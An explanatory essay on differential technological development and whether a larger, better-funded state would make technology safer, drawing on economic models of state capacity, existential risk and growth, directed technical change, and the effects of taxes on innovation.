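# Differential technological development and the state: would a larger, better-funded government make technology safer?

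## What do differential technological development and state capacity mean?

Differential technological development (DTD) is the strategy of delaying dangerous technologies and advancing beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Existential Risks* (2002), and it has since drawn particular interest from people who worry about synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Governments fund research and regulate the technologies it produces, so they are obvious candidates to carry out the strategy. Judging whether more money or more skill would help them do it better requires ideas from economics and political science, chiefly state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do.

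### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom came to DTD by considering the weakness of bans. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology that is feasible and promises large profits. Many independent powers share the world, their surveillance is limited, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories that an inspector might notice. How much this matters depends on the damage one violation can do. Rules against ozone-destroying chemicals can still serve their purpose if some people break them, but a ban on destructive microscopic machines that copy themselves in the wild, a hazard that much concerned him at the time, would have to prevent every violation.

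People can influence how fast particular technologies arrive and, potentially, in which order. In biotechnology, for example, Bostrom would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He wants defences in place before many people have the weapons, because knowledge is very hard to contain once it has spread. That order isn't guaranteed. He cites Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead produced a mousepox virus with 100% mortality. It still killed half of vaccinated mice. The researchers soon published the work openly.

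Bostrom's larger subject was existential risk, the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential for "desirable future development", as he puts it in a later paper, *Existential Risk*. On his account, neither a worldwide recession nor a world war fought with conventional weapons would qualify, since humanity could eventually recover from both. Existential risk matters for DTD because societies normally learn to handle hazards by trial and error, writing better rules after accidents. That method doesn't work for a disaster from which humanity cannot recover, so the protection has to be in place beforehand.

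Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technological development*, an introduction posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the main passages. In them he answers an objection that scientists often raise when a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field, which is that if the technology is feasible, someone will develop it anyway, so the cut achieves nothing. The objection rests on what he calls the technological completion conjecture, the claim that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that technology could provide. Bostrom replies that funding could matter even if the conjecture is true, because it makes a difference when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and governments can alter all of these by raising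 or cutting research funding. He also notes that researchers almost never raise the objection against an increase in their funding, although it would apply equally well.

The same introduction borrows from Paul Christiano an argument for attending to relative speed and not to speed in general. Suppose one could replace the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People alive in that century would have a much better time of it, but in the long run the same things would happen, only a hundred years sooner. Changing which technology precedes which can alter what happens at all. (Others hold that faster growth might itself lower existential risk, so the argument does not settle the matter.)

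Bostrom restated the definition in 2019, and Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) presents both versions. The 2002 wording is about the "implementation" of technologies and prioritizes those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. The 2019 wording refers to development instead, explicitly mentions existential risk, and also prioritizes technologies that protect against nature, so a telescope survey that finds dangerous asteroids fits it better.

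Nielsen accepts the general idea but thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology, without any direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. If so, a technology's commercial potential partly depends on politics. Nielsen also points to ASML, a company with a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed it in 2018 to restrict sales to China, and people in the industry told him that rivals would find it surprisingly hard to catch up. These examples weaken Bostrom's premise about prohibition more than they weaken DTD, since an imperfect ban that delays a technology by ten years is itself a way to change the order in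 which technologies arrive.

### Which technologies to advance

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) give the fullest academic treatment in *Differential technology development*. Bostrom wrote chiefly about threats to humanity as a whole, but they apply the approach to any specific technological risk and ask how the people managing it might shift the timing of innovations across a portfolio of technologies. Their opening example is climate change, where governments and firms have advanced low-emission technologies to limit harm from other technologies.

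Differential technological development (DTD) means delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and favoring three kinds that reduce it. Defensive technologies protect people against a danger that still exists, as a vaccine does against a virus. Safety technologies change the risky product itself so that it does less harm. Nielsen counts one example, better safety engineering in aircraft, among the clear cases of DTD. Substitutes provide much the same benefit by less dangerous means, as when a wind farm replaces a coal plant. These differences matter to funders because a vaccine is useful even if the maker of the virus won't cooperate, whereas a safety feature does nothing until manufacturers fit it, and a substitute helps only if customers switch to it from the existing product.

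Sandbrink and colleagues say that differential technological development requires that someone can anticipate what a technology will do and that someone can change its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as one of several ways to generate options, which policymakers should then examine more broadly. They expect it to inform philanthropic funding and companies' choices as well as government research priorities and regulation. People also disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield, one of Nielsen's examples, may tempt its owner to strike first.

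### Public goods and externalities

Arguments for state involvement use two terms from economics. One is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so private sellers supply too little of it. National defence is the standard example, because an army that keeps out an invader protects people who evade taxes as well as those who pay them. Bostrom described a reduction in existential risk as a public good for the entire world, which markets may therefore supply less of than people need.

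An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. In a note to the 2014 argument, which *Differential technological development* also reproduces, Bostrom describes how research can create one. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit B to its inventors and the country that sponsors them, but imposes a larger total harm H on everyone, perhaps as added risk. Even an unselfish sponsor who is sure that someone else will build it anyway may decide that he might as well collect B. But if every possible sponsor reasons this way, the world suffers H even though it outweighs B.

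### What a state can do and what it collects

Economists distinguish a strong government from a big one, though in ordinary speech the two often mean the same thing. Besley and Persson (2009), in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, define state capacity as the state's ability to implement a range of policies. Historical sociologists such as Charles Tilly had used the term for the power to raise revenue, and Besley and Persson widened it to include enforcing contracts and regulating markets.

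Fiscal capacity is the part of state capacity that concerns revenue. It includes competent tax auditors, institutions that can collect income tax at source, and the administration that a value-added tax requires. War has often prompted states to build these. In a companion article, *The Origins of State Capacity*, Besley and Persson (2009) note that Britain first introduced an income tax under the pressure of the Napoleonic Wars and began collecting it through pay-as-you-earn in 1944.

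Their model treats fiscal capacity, written τ, as a ceiling. People can earn a fraction 1 − τ of their income in an informal sector where the tax collector cannot reach it. The tax rate t that a government sets must therefore satisfy

t ≤ τ.

If τ, the ceiling on the tax rate, is 0.5, the government can tax at any rate up to 50%, but it cannot collect 60% even if the law sets that rate. Raising the ceiling requires investment now for possible revenue later, and each increase costs more than the one before. Legal capacity, which means courts, judges and property registers, similarly limits how well the state can support markets.

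The size of the state, as distinct from its capacity, is taxes or public spending as a share of national income. It reflects both the rate a government has chosen, t, and the highest rate it could enforce. The usual source for rich countries is the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy economies. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), taxes in 2024 came to 45.2% of gross domestic product (GDP) in Denmark, the highest ratio among its members, and 25.6% in the United States. The average was 34.1%. These provisional figures cover all levels of government and include compulsory social security contributions. Ireland's ratio was lower still, at 21.7%, but Ireland is a poor example of a low-tax country because much of the fall in its ratio came from an exceptional jump in its measured GDP in 2015.

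The gap of almost twenty percentage points between Denmark and the United States does not measure a difference in their ability to collect tax. The American ratio fell from 28.0% in 2022 to 25.6% in 2023, and American tax collectors are very unlikely to have become that much less competent in a year. The ratio also does not show how much money a government raises. The United States takes a much smaller share of a vastly larger economy, and for a research programme that needs a fixed budget, the amount raised may matter more than the share.

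Muñoz-Sobrado, Piolatto and colleagues (2024) review the economic literature in *The Taxing Challenges of the State* and warn against inferring a state's quality from its size. A large public sector may belong to an efficient state that provides generous services, or to an inefficient one that lives off its population. Official accounts can also misstate the state's size. The review cites research on the police in Kinshasa, where bribes came to as much as five times the fines officers collected, so the state took much more from the public than it recorded.

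One proposed ideal measure of fiscal capacity is the net revenue a state collects per euro of tax levied on paper, after evasion and collection costs. Under the same proposal, administrative capacity is how efficiently a state delivers a particular result, judged by comparing the actual cost of providing a good with the lowest possible cost. Administrative capacity bears directly on DTD because a government would need officials who can judge which research is dangerous, run a grants agency and inspect a laboratory in order to steer technology, and a tax ratio doesn't measure those abilities.

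### Three questions in one

Nobody appears to have made the full argument from higher taxes to safer technology in a single work. Its steps come from separate literatures, and one step could be wrong even if the others are right.

A government with more revenue could pay for vaccines and safety tests that no firm finds profitable, but it could also spend the money on pensions or interest payments and leave research funding unchanged.

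At any given level of taxation, a government that can assess hazards and enforce rules has options that a less competent one lacks. But these skills are useful for more than protection, since a competent ministry can run a weapons programme as well as a vaccine programme.

Will the state choose the safer direction? Besley and Persson's model shows why this needs an answer of its own. They divide the population into two equal groups, one of which governs. In the version set out in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, the rulers spend revenue on public goods only if

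α > 2(1 − θ),

where α is the value of a unit of public goods and θ, somewhere between zero and one half, is the weight that the rulers give to the other group. Rulers who care equally about both groups (θ = ½) will pay for public goods once α exceeds 1. Rulers who care only about their own side (θ = 0) hold out until it exceeds 2. Below the threshold they still tax the other group as heavily as they can, and they hand the proceeds to their own supporters.

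A rise in fiscal capacity therefore funds either more public goods or larger transfers to the ruling group, depending on conditions. The model is simple and its main example of a public good is defence, but any proposal to strengthen the state for the sake of safety faces the same two possible outcomes. The difference between them matters more for some of the measures Bostrom favoured, including surveillance and international enforcement, because a government could turn these against the people they were meant to protect.

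## Why might a better-funded state favour safer technology?

The argument that more public revenue would make technology safer has four premises:

1. Protection against catastrophe is largely a public good, so markets supply too little of it.
2. Dangerous technologies often sell well, so markets supply them early.
3. Only a body that can tax and compel can pay for protection on a large scale and restrain the people who would build the dangerous technology anyway.
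4. A government with more money and power would use them in this way.

The first two premises come from economics, and Bostrom's remarks on public goods and profitable technologies contain a version of both. The third adds the institutional claim that no voluntary arrangement can overcome the temptation to let others pay for a public good. The fourth is an uncertain prediction about politics. An economist can work out what a government ought to buy without knowing whether its ministers will buy it, and in Besley and Persson's model, rulers may give extra revenue to their own supporters.

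Even if all four premises hold, more revenue helps only where a lack of revenue was the obstacle. When a rich country neglects a cheap vaccine programme, for example, the obstacle is something else.

### Safety that customers can see

Markets supply some kinds of safety well. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year and sales never recovered. Other manufacturers learned from the crashes and built much safer jets. The danger to passengers was immediate and obvious to everyone, so an unsafe manufacturer lost customers. In many industries, firms that foresee such a loss make their products safe before the first sale, though Nielsen adds that regulators often help.

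This feedback fails when customers don't notice the harm or don't suffer it themselves. Nielsen's list of conditions includes harm that falls on outsiders, takes many years to appear, is hard to measure, or is spread thinly over a large population. He uses the term "non-market parts of safety" for protections that firms have no short-term commercial interest in supplying. This category is wider than externalities. For example, many car companies long opposed seat-belt laws, although seat belts mostly protect the people inside the car.

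The history of refrigerators includes both a market success and a market failure. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These were safer in a kitchen but damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand how. Governments then agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required a worldwide switch to other chemicals. Nielsen points out that Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from the switch. He wonders how well the treaty would have done if Du Pont had opposed it. The episode is good evidence for the part of premise 3 about compulsion, but weaker evidence for the part about public money, since a private company had started the search for substitutes.

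Premise 1 is therefore too broad as a claim about safety in general, but stronger for catastrophes. Aircraft makers could learn from the Comet crashes because the industry and nearly all of its customers survived them.

Premise 2 depends on the same conditions. A motorist who bought leaded petrol got the benefit at once, while other people breathed much of the lead. But private incentives don't always bring a risky technology too early. In *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk*, Pitsuwan (2022) models successive generations that experiment with a technology which benefits them privately but may cause a temporary catastrophe. The generations may experiment too much or too little. Because the harm also falls on others, each generation has a reason to experiment pre-emptively, but the chance to learn from other people's trials encourages caution. Premise 2 also leaves out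 nuclear weapons, which governments ordered themselves and which Nielsen places largely outside the market.

### Direction and speed

A government with more money could try to make all technology advance faster. Christiano thinks this would do little for the far future, although he believes most people underestimate how much progress improves lives. He thinks progress may be the most important consideration for anyone who cares only about the next hundred or even five hundred years.

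His argument begins with the fact that growth must eventually slow almost to nothing. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as the whole of modern society. Our distant descendants will therefore live after progress has mostly stopped, however fast it was, but a permanent disaster along the way would matter to them a great deal.

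Faster progress would reduce the danger if disasters came at fixed times, as asteroids do, because people would have better technology by then. Christiano puts the chance of natural disasters and contact with aliens together at less than 0.01% a year, which could still add up to almost 10% over a thousand years. For natural disasters alone, the true figure is probably much lower. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.1% over a thousand years.

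Humans create the larger dangers, and Christiano thinks speeding up progress in general barely reduces them, because it brings new problems forward almost as fast as it improves people's ability to cope with them. He concludes that the balance between solving problems and creating them matters about ten times as much as the overall pace. If he is right, doubling a science budget without changing what it pays for would do little for long-term safety.

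### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner are more favourable to rapid technological development. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they argue that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A society that stops developing technology must still live with any dangerous technologies it already has, whereas earlier work on the trade-off between growth and safety assumed that it would be perfectly safe.

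The 2024 version sets out the model in steps. The first leaves out policy altogether. At each level of technology, A, the world faces a hazard rate δ, which is the chance of catastrophe per year. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk X, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe for ever is e^(−X). One can also add it up over levels of technology:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

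where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time people spend there. If a certain stage carries a hazard of 0.1% a year, twenty years in it add 0.02 to X, and hurrying through in ten adds only 0.01. Faster progress therefore lowers the total, provided that the total is finite. If the hazard never falls fast enough for that, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary acceleration can't change this. Permanent stagnation has the same result. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving five thousand years is below 1%.

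Nothing so far explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. The second step therefore adds a planner, who decides what fraction x of potential consumption people actually enjoy. The planner gives up the rest for safety, either by banning risky methods of production or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard is now

δ = δ̄A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant. If x stays the same, better technology makes the world more dangerous. But because β is larger than α, a society that held its consumption steady and put all further growth into safety would see the hazard fall.

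Whether the planner wants to do this depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5 in their simulation, a central estimate from macroeconomics. At that value, doubling consumption makes an extra dollar worth only about 35% as much. Giving up 1% of consumption then hurts about 30% less, even though it is twice as many dollars. A richer society also has more to lose in a catastrophe.

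While people are poor, the planner makes no sacrifices and accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive, so the hazard climbs. Past a certain level of wealth safety becomes worth buying, and the planner chooses x so that

C^(1−γ) = βδv,

where C is consumption and v is the expected value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of a small proportional increase in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the danger that comes with it. When γ is above 1, the left side keeps shrinking as people grow richer while v approaches an upper limit, so δ has to fall. The hazard rises and then declines, which the two economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that first worsens and later improves as countries develop. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard does not fall fast enough and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

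In the simulation, potential consumption grows by 2% a year and the hazard today is 0.1%. The hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the date when the hazard peaks is not a forecast. With these parameters, consumption eventually grows by only 0.8% a year, and the fraction of potential output that people consume shrinks towards zero. Faster growth makes the world safer in the simulation largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner state explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies.

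Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending on health and a sharp increase in research on alternative energy. Health care is weak evidence for the kind of safety in premise 1, because a patient who pays for an operation gets most of the benefit. Alternative energy is a better parallel, because the whole world benefits from lower emissions.

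The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of the model. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper, he objected that the draft treated consumption as the source of existential risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model, in which technology raises the hazard directly, withstands this objection.

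### When policy falls short

The planner is an idealisation, and the 2024 version includes an example of what can happen without one. Suppose that protective policy improves with the passing years, t, at a pace that technology does not affect:

δ = A / (1 + t)².

If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk comes to 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero. A regulator whose skills improve slowly, however fast the industry moves, would be in roughly this position. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a general slowdown can reduce cumulative risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that existing policy is far from optimal.

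Other economists describe how such a failure could come about. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats the Kuznets result but adds that a lack of coordination may prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) identifies a problem even for a well-coordinated society, which is that people who may not have a future have less reason to invest in it, so a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent extinction. Nielsen, by contrast, finds from the Montreal Protocol, clean-air laws and the treaty against nuclear proliferation that people respond better when they anticipate a worse threat. In his examples, people broadly agreed on the threat and thought they could avert it. He expects agreement on advanced AI to be much harder to reach, partly because some companies have an interest in sowing doubt.

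The benefit of speed also depends on where the danger comes from. The steps above concern what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which lasts for as long as people live with a technology. Transition risk comes from developing something new, as when an experiment goes wrong. If each experiment carries a fixed danger, running it ten years earlier leaves the total unchanged, which is close to what Christiano assumes. If doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly danger, faster growth makes transition risk worse. In the 2024 model, good policy can reverse even this, because the planner responds to faster progress by taking more precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their equations favour this result, because they fit a safeguard that can cover many experiments at once, such as wastewater monitoring, better than safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

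State risk favours moving quickly and transition risk may favour moving slowly, so the safest speed can lie in between. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes a passage making this point from the latest version, but concludes that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. That goes too far, since a society already moving faster than the safest speed would be safer if it slowed down.

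How much a government would gain by delaying a technology depends on what people do with the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses a scenario in which AI developers must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe under a ceiling and finish within 30 months, compared with 18 at full speed. To stay under the ceiling, safety research must cut the final model's hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes at least 17.2 months even if all computing power is devoted to safety. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits. Gan's numbers come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Still, the calculation is a reason to treat the two halves of premise 3 together, because a government that delays a technology without paying for protection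 may gain little from the delay.

All of this concerns speeding up technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the speed of all research, so they do not contradict Christiano about direction. A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly suggests raising the share of resources spent on safety while leaving growth alone. This would lower the peak of the risk curve, whereas faster growth only shortens the time spent near it.

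The model gives only limited support to the idea that a better-funded state would favour safer technology. In the model, the planner's demand for safety depends on society's total wealth, not on the share the government collects in tax. A higher share could help if a real government needs the revenue to do what the planner does. But if the taxes slowed growth, they would also delay when people want to buy more safety.

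### Donors and defensive accelerationism

Philanthropy is the main alternative to state funding for protection. Donors don't have to win an election or fit their grants into an existing government programme, so they can back neglected research early. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, helped fund Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work on existential risk. Some people can also overcome the free-rider problem through altruism, because they will pay for a public good even though strangers receive nearly all the benefit.

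The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who cite the figure, think it greatly understates what society gives up for safety, because it omits the cost of regulation and counts little of the spending that also aims to prevent smaller disasters. Even so, donors would struggle to reach the scale that some economists have in mind. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified.

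Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promotes a related approach called defensive accelerationism. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines and better computer security, and he prefers those that don't concentrate power in a central authority. His approach addresses the worry about premise 3 that a state able to restrain every dangerous inventor could restrain many other people too. It is also practical where a defence works without everyone's cooperation. For example, a programmer can publish a security tool for anyone to use without a new law.

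Nielsen worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, simple and inexpensive instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks some could be so hard to defend against that the only protection is to suppress the branches of science that lead to them. Donors can refuse to fund such research and try to persuade others to do the same, but they can't forbid it.

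Governments also have measures short of a ban. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build human-level AI. In their model, giving each firm more resources always makes the AI's expected arrival sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster. They find that merging competitors, regulating their resources, helping them commit to restraint or adding a cautious public developer to the race can each improve outcomes in some settings. A rich enough foundation could also finance a cautious developer, but it would have no authority over the other firms.

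## Do taxes slow dangerous technology more than safe technology?

The tax a government uses to fund protective research may itself change what people invent. A general tax applies to income or profits from any source, while a targeted tax applies to a particular activity because that activity does harm, as a carbon tax applies to fuels that release carbon dioxide. A tax on AI could be of either kind, depending on what the law taxes. As Stantcheva notes in *The Effects of Taxes on Innovation*, governments typically set income taxes to raise revenue and redistribute income, so any change in what people invent is a side effect. A targeted tax is meant to change behaviour, so a very successful one is a poor source of money. For example, a carbon tax that ended the burning of coal would collect nothing from coal.

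Economists traditionally recommend a Pigovian tax for pollution, which charges polluters for the harm they do to others. In early climate models, which took technological progress as given, the best policy was a Pigovian tax on greenhouse gases that rose over time, according to the review *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022). Later work used the theory of directed technical change, which explains how prices, taxes and subsidies affect which kinds of technology get invented.

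### Why inventors follow the larger market

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built the model that much of this literature starts from. In it, firms make the economy's output, Y, from a clean input, C, and a dirty input, D, which one can think of as renewable and fossil energy:

Y = (C^((ε−1)/ε) + D^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, meaning that using more of one raises the need for the other. Production of the dirty input damages the environment, which cannot recover once the damage passes a certain point.

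In each period, every scientist chooses whether to work on clean or dirty machines. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed proportion and holds a patent on it for one period. Scientists go where they expect the higher profit. If R is the expected profit from clean research divided by the expected profit from dirty research, then

R = h × p^(1/(1−α)) × L × A,

where each letter on the right except α is also a ratio of clean to dirty: h compares the chances of success, p the prices of the two inputs, L the numbers of workers who use the machines, and A the average quality of the machines. The constant α reflects how much machines contribute to production, and Acemoglu and colleagues set it at one third.

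At the outset, the number of workers (L) and existing productivity (A) both favour dirty research. More people work with dirty machines, so a better one has more potential buyers. Inventors also build on what already exists, and a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one. Prices favour clean research, because the clean sector is less advanced and its product is therefore scarce and expensive. But when customers can substitute the dirty input for the clean one, the price effect is too weak to redirect research. Scientists therefore improve dirty technology, which makes further dirty research even more attractive. If the government does nothing, dirty production grows until it causes a disaster.

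The size of the disadvantage depends heavily on ε. With equal chances of success, R is roughly A^((1−α)(ε−1)). Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. If ε is 3, clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research. If ε is 10, it earns less than 2% as much, because almost everyone buys whichever input is cheaper.

### Why a temporary push can be enough

A government can change the comparison by subsidising the profits from clean research. In the example with ε at 3, a subsidy of somewhat more than 150% would draw every scientist into the clean sector. Only clean machines would then improve. At the 2% a year that Acemoglu and colleagues assume, they would catch up with dirty machines in about 35 years. After that, scientists would stay in the clean sector without a subsidy, so a temporary subsidy could need to last a generation.

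Catching up does not always prevent the disaster. If ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is one third, dirty production stops growing in the long run, and a temporary subsidy is enough provided the environment starts in good condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the cleaner economy's growth keeps raising demand for the dirty input, so the government has to intervene permanently. If the inputs are complements, only an end to long-run growth avoids disaster.

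Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines a subsidy for clean research with a carbon tax. The tax immediately cuts emissions from existing coal power stations, which the subsidy does little about, and it also discourages dirty research by shrinking the market for dirty machines. However, a government that relied on the tax alone would have to set it very high. In one of their simulations, with ε at 10 and future welfare discounted at 1.5% a year, the initial carbon tax has to be 40 times as high without the subsidy as with it, which lowers consumption more than necessary in the early years. The subsidy also corrects a problem unrelated to pollution, that scientists earn nothing when their discoveries help later inventors.

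How well this carries over to differential technological development depends on the kind of protection. Substitutes such as wind farms fit the model directly. Safety technologies fit a variant in which scientists can either make machines more productive or make them pollute less. In that variant the subsidy has to be permanent and slows long-run growth, because it makes polluting machines cleaner without replacing them. The model applies least well to defences. Acemoglu and colleagues mention techniques that would help the environment recover from pollution, but leave them out to concentrate on what private firms might develop. Nobody would research such techniques without intervention, they note, because they are pure public goods. A vaccine has buyers once a disease is spreading, but a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has released yet has few, so a government that stopped funding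 one could not expect firms to take over.

In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues add a second country and find that regulation in the rich North alone may avert a global disaster if the inputs are close enough substitutes. This is encouraging for a state that cannot tax foreign laboratories, but again only where the safer technology can replace the dangerous one.

### Fuel prices and car patents

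*Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory on the car industry, using firms' patents across 80 countries over several decades. It separated dirty patents, for internal combustion engines, from clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and compared each firm's patents with the fuel prices, including tax, that the firm faced. Firms that faced higher prices tended to patent more clean technology and less dirty technology.

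That second effect matters here because a tax that only added clean research would not delay the dangerous kind. Aghion and colleagues also found that firms with a history of dirty inventions tended to keep making them, and that other firms' inventions had a similar influence. A government that wants to make such an industry cleaner has to overcome current incentives as well as this path dependence, which would later help keep the industry clean.

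Older studies support the same conclusion. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on air conditioners by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, who found that inventors made them cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable and more efficient to run after the oil price rises. Popp found a similar response in American patents for energy-saving technology from 1970 to 1994. In the lecture *Green Innovation*, Hémous (2024) attributes much of the difference in carbon emissions per person between otherwise similar countries to choices about the direction of technology. The patent studies can't establish this broader claim, because countries that choose different technologies usually differ in other ways too.

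A targeted tax suits cars because fuel is easy to measure, each litre does roughly the same damage, and drivers who pay more for fuel want cars that use less. A quantity that tracks the danger of a biology experiment is much harder to find. A tax also lets people continue if they are willing to pay, which is unacceptable when a single experiment could cause a catastrophe.

### Income and profit taxes

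Suppose instead that the government taxes all profits at the same rate, t. A scientist then keeps a fraction 1 − t of the profit from either kind of research, so the tax cancels out of the comparison and R is unchanged. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the tax would not even reduce the amount of research, because the number of scientists is fixed and they can only choose which sector to work in.

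Real inventors can respond to taxes by working less, changing jobs or moving away. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) measured these responses in the United States by tracing individual inventors through patent records and matching them to the income and corporate taxes of the states where they lived. Its main sample covers 1940 to 2000 and includes 1.74 million inventors with 2.78 million patents.

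Akcigit and colleagues express their results using the share of income that people keep after tax. At their sample's average rate of 34% for a high earner, that share is 66%. A 1% increase in it, to about 66.7%, was associated with 1.8% more patents in the state three years later. The corresponding figure for corporate tax was 2.8%. These estimates compare each state with its own past and with the national trend, but a state that cuts taxes may also help business in other ways at the same time. When the researchers compared changes over ten to twenty years, which removes more of the effect of those other measures, the figures fell to 0.8–1.5% for personal taxes and 1.3–2.0% for corporate taxes.

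They also used changes in federal tax, which no single state controls. These changes affect states differently, partly because some states let residents deduct federal tax from their taxable income. These estimates were slightly larger than the first set. Finally, they compared each state that had an unusually large tax reform with a weighted average of similar states that had no such reform. Three or four years after a large tax increase, the state had roughly 12% to 15% fewer patents and inventors than its comparison group. This is a surprisingly strong response for personal taxes, since the average large reform was only 2.25 percentage points and reduced the share that a high earner keeps by about 3.4%.

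Akcigit and colleagues conclude that corporate taxes reduce a state's innovation almost entirely through relocation, while personal taxes do so mostly by causing inventors to produce less. Moving a laboratory from New York to Texas does little to reduce the danger from its technology, and moving it to a country with weaker safety rules might increase that danger.

Taxes did not noticeably change the average quality of patents, as measured by how often later patents cited them. Inventors responded less to taxes where many others worked in the same field, and less after 1970 than before. Akcigit and colleagues provide good evidence that broad taxes reduce invention, but they did not separate dangerous inventions from protective ones, so their study cannot show whether taxes reduce both by the same proportion.

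There are reasons to doubt that taxes would slow dangerous technology more than safe technology. Inventors who worked for companies responded to corporate tax, while independent inventors showed no clear response to it but reacted much more strongly to personal tax. Taxes could therefore shift the balance between dangerous and protective research if companies did most of one kind and individuals most of the other. Finance may matter too. Atanassov and Liu (2020), in *Can Corporate Income Tax Cuts Stimulate Innovation?*, found that large corporate tax cuts raised innovation, mostly after two or more years, and that increases lowered it. They argue that tax reduces the future income a firm can promise investors. If makers of protective technology depend more on outside investors than established firms do, a profits tax would hurt them more.

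A general tax could slow dangerous commercial research somewhat more than protective research that doesn't seek a profit. Governments and donors fund this protective research, and a profits tax does not directly reduce government grants. But a general tax would also slow harmless commercial research and leave donors with less to give.

### The case against broad taxes

Maxwell Tabarrok argues for lower taxes in a review of work by Akcigit and colleagues. The economics blog Marginal Revolution calls the review excellent in *Two From the Tabarrok Brothers* (2024). Tabarrok argues that inventors already receive too little of the value they create for other people, so governments should stop taxing what they do receive before designing new subsidies. He would not pay for the tax cuts by reducing public research, which he considers very valuable.

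He also estimates what a tax cut would cost per additional patent. The top tenth of American earners pay about $1.6 trillion in federal income tax, so he puts the cost of a 1% cut at $16 billion. If patents rise by 1.9%, that is about 6,650 more a year, at roughly $2.4 million each. This is slightly less than the estimated cost per patent of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, where $10 million yields 3.1 private-sector patents, or about $3.2 million each.

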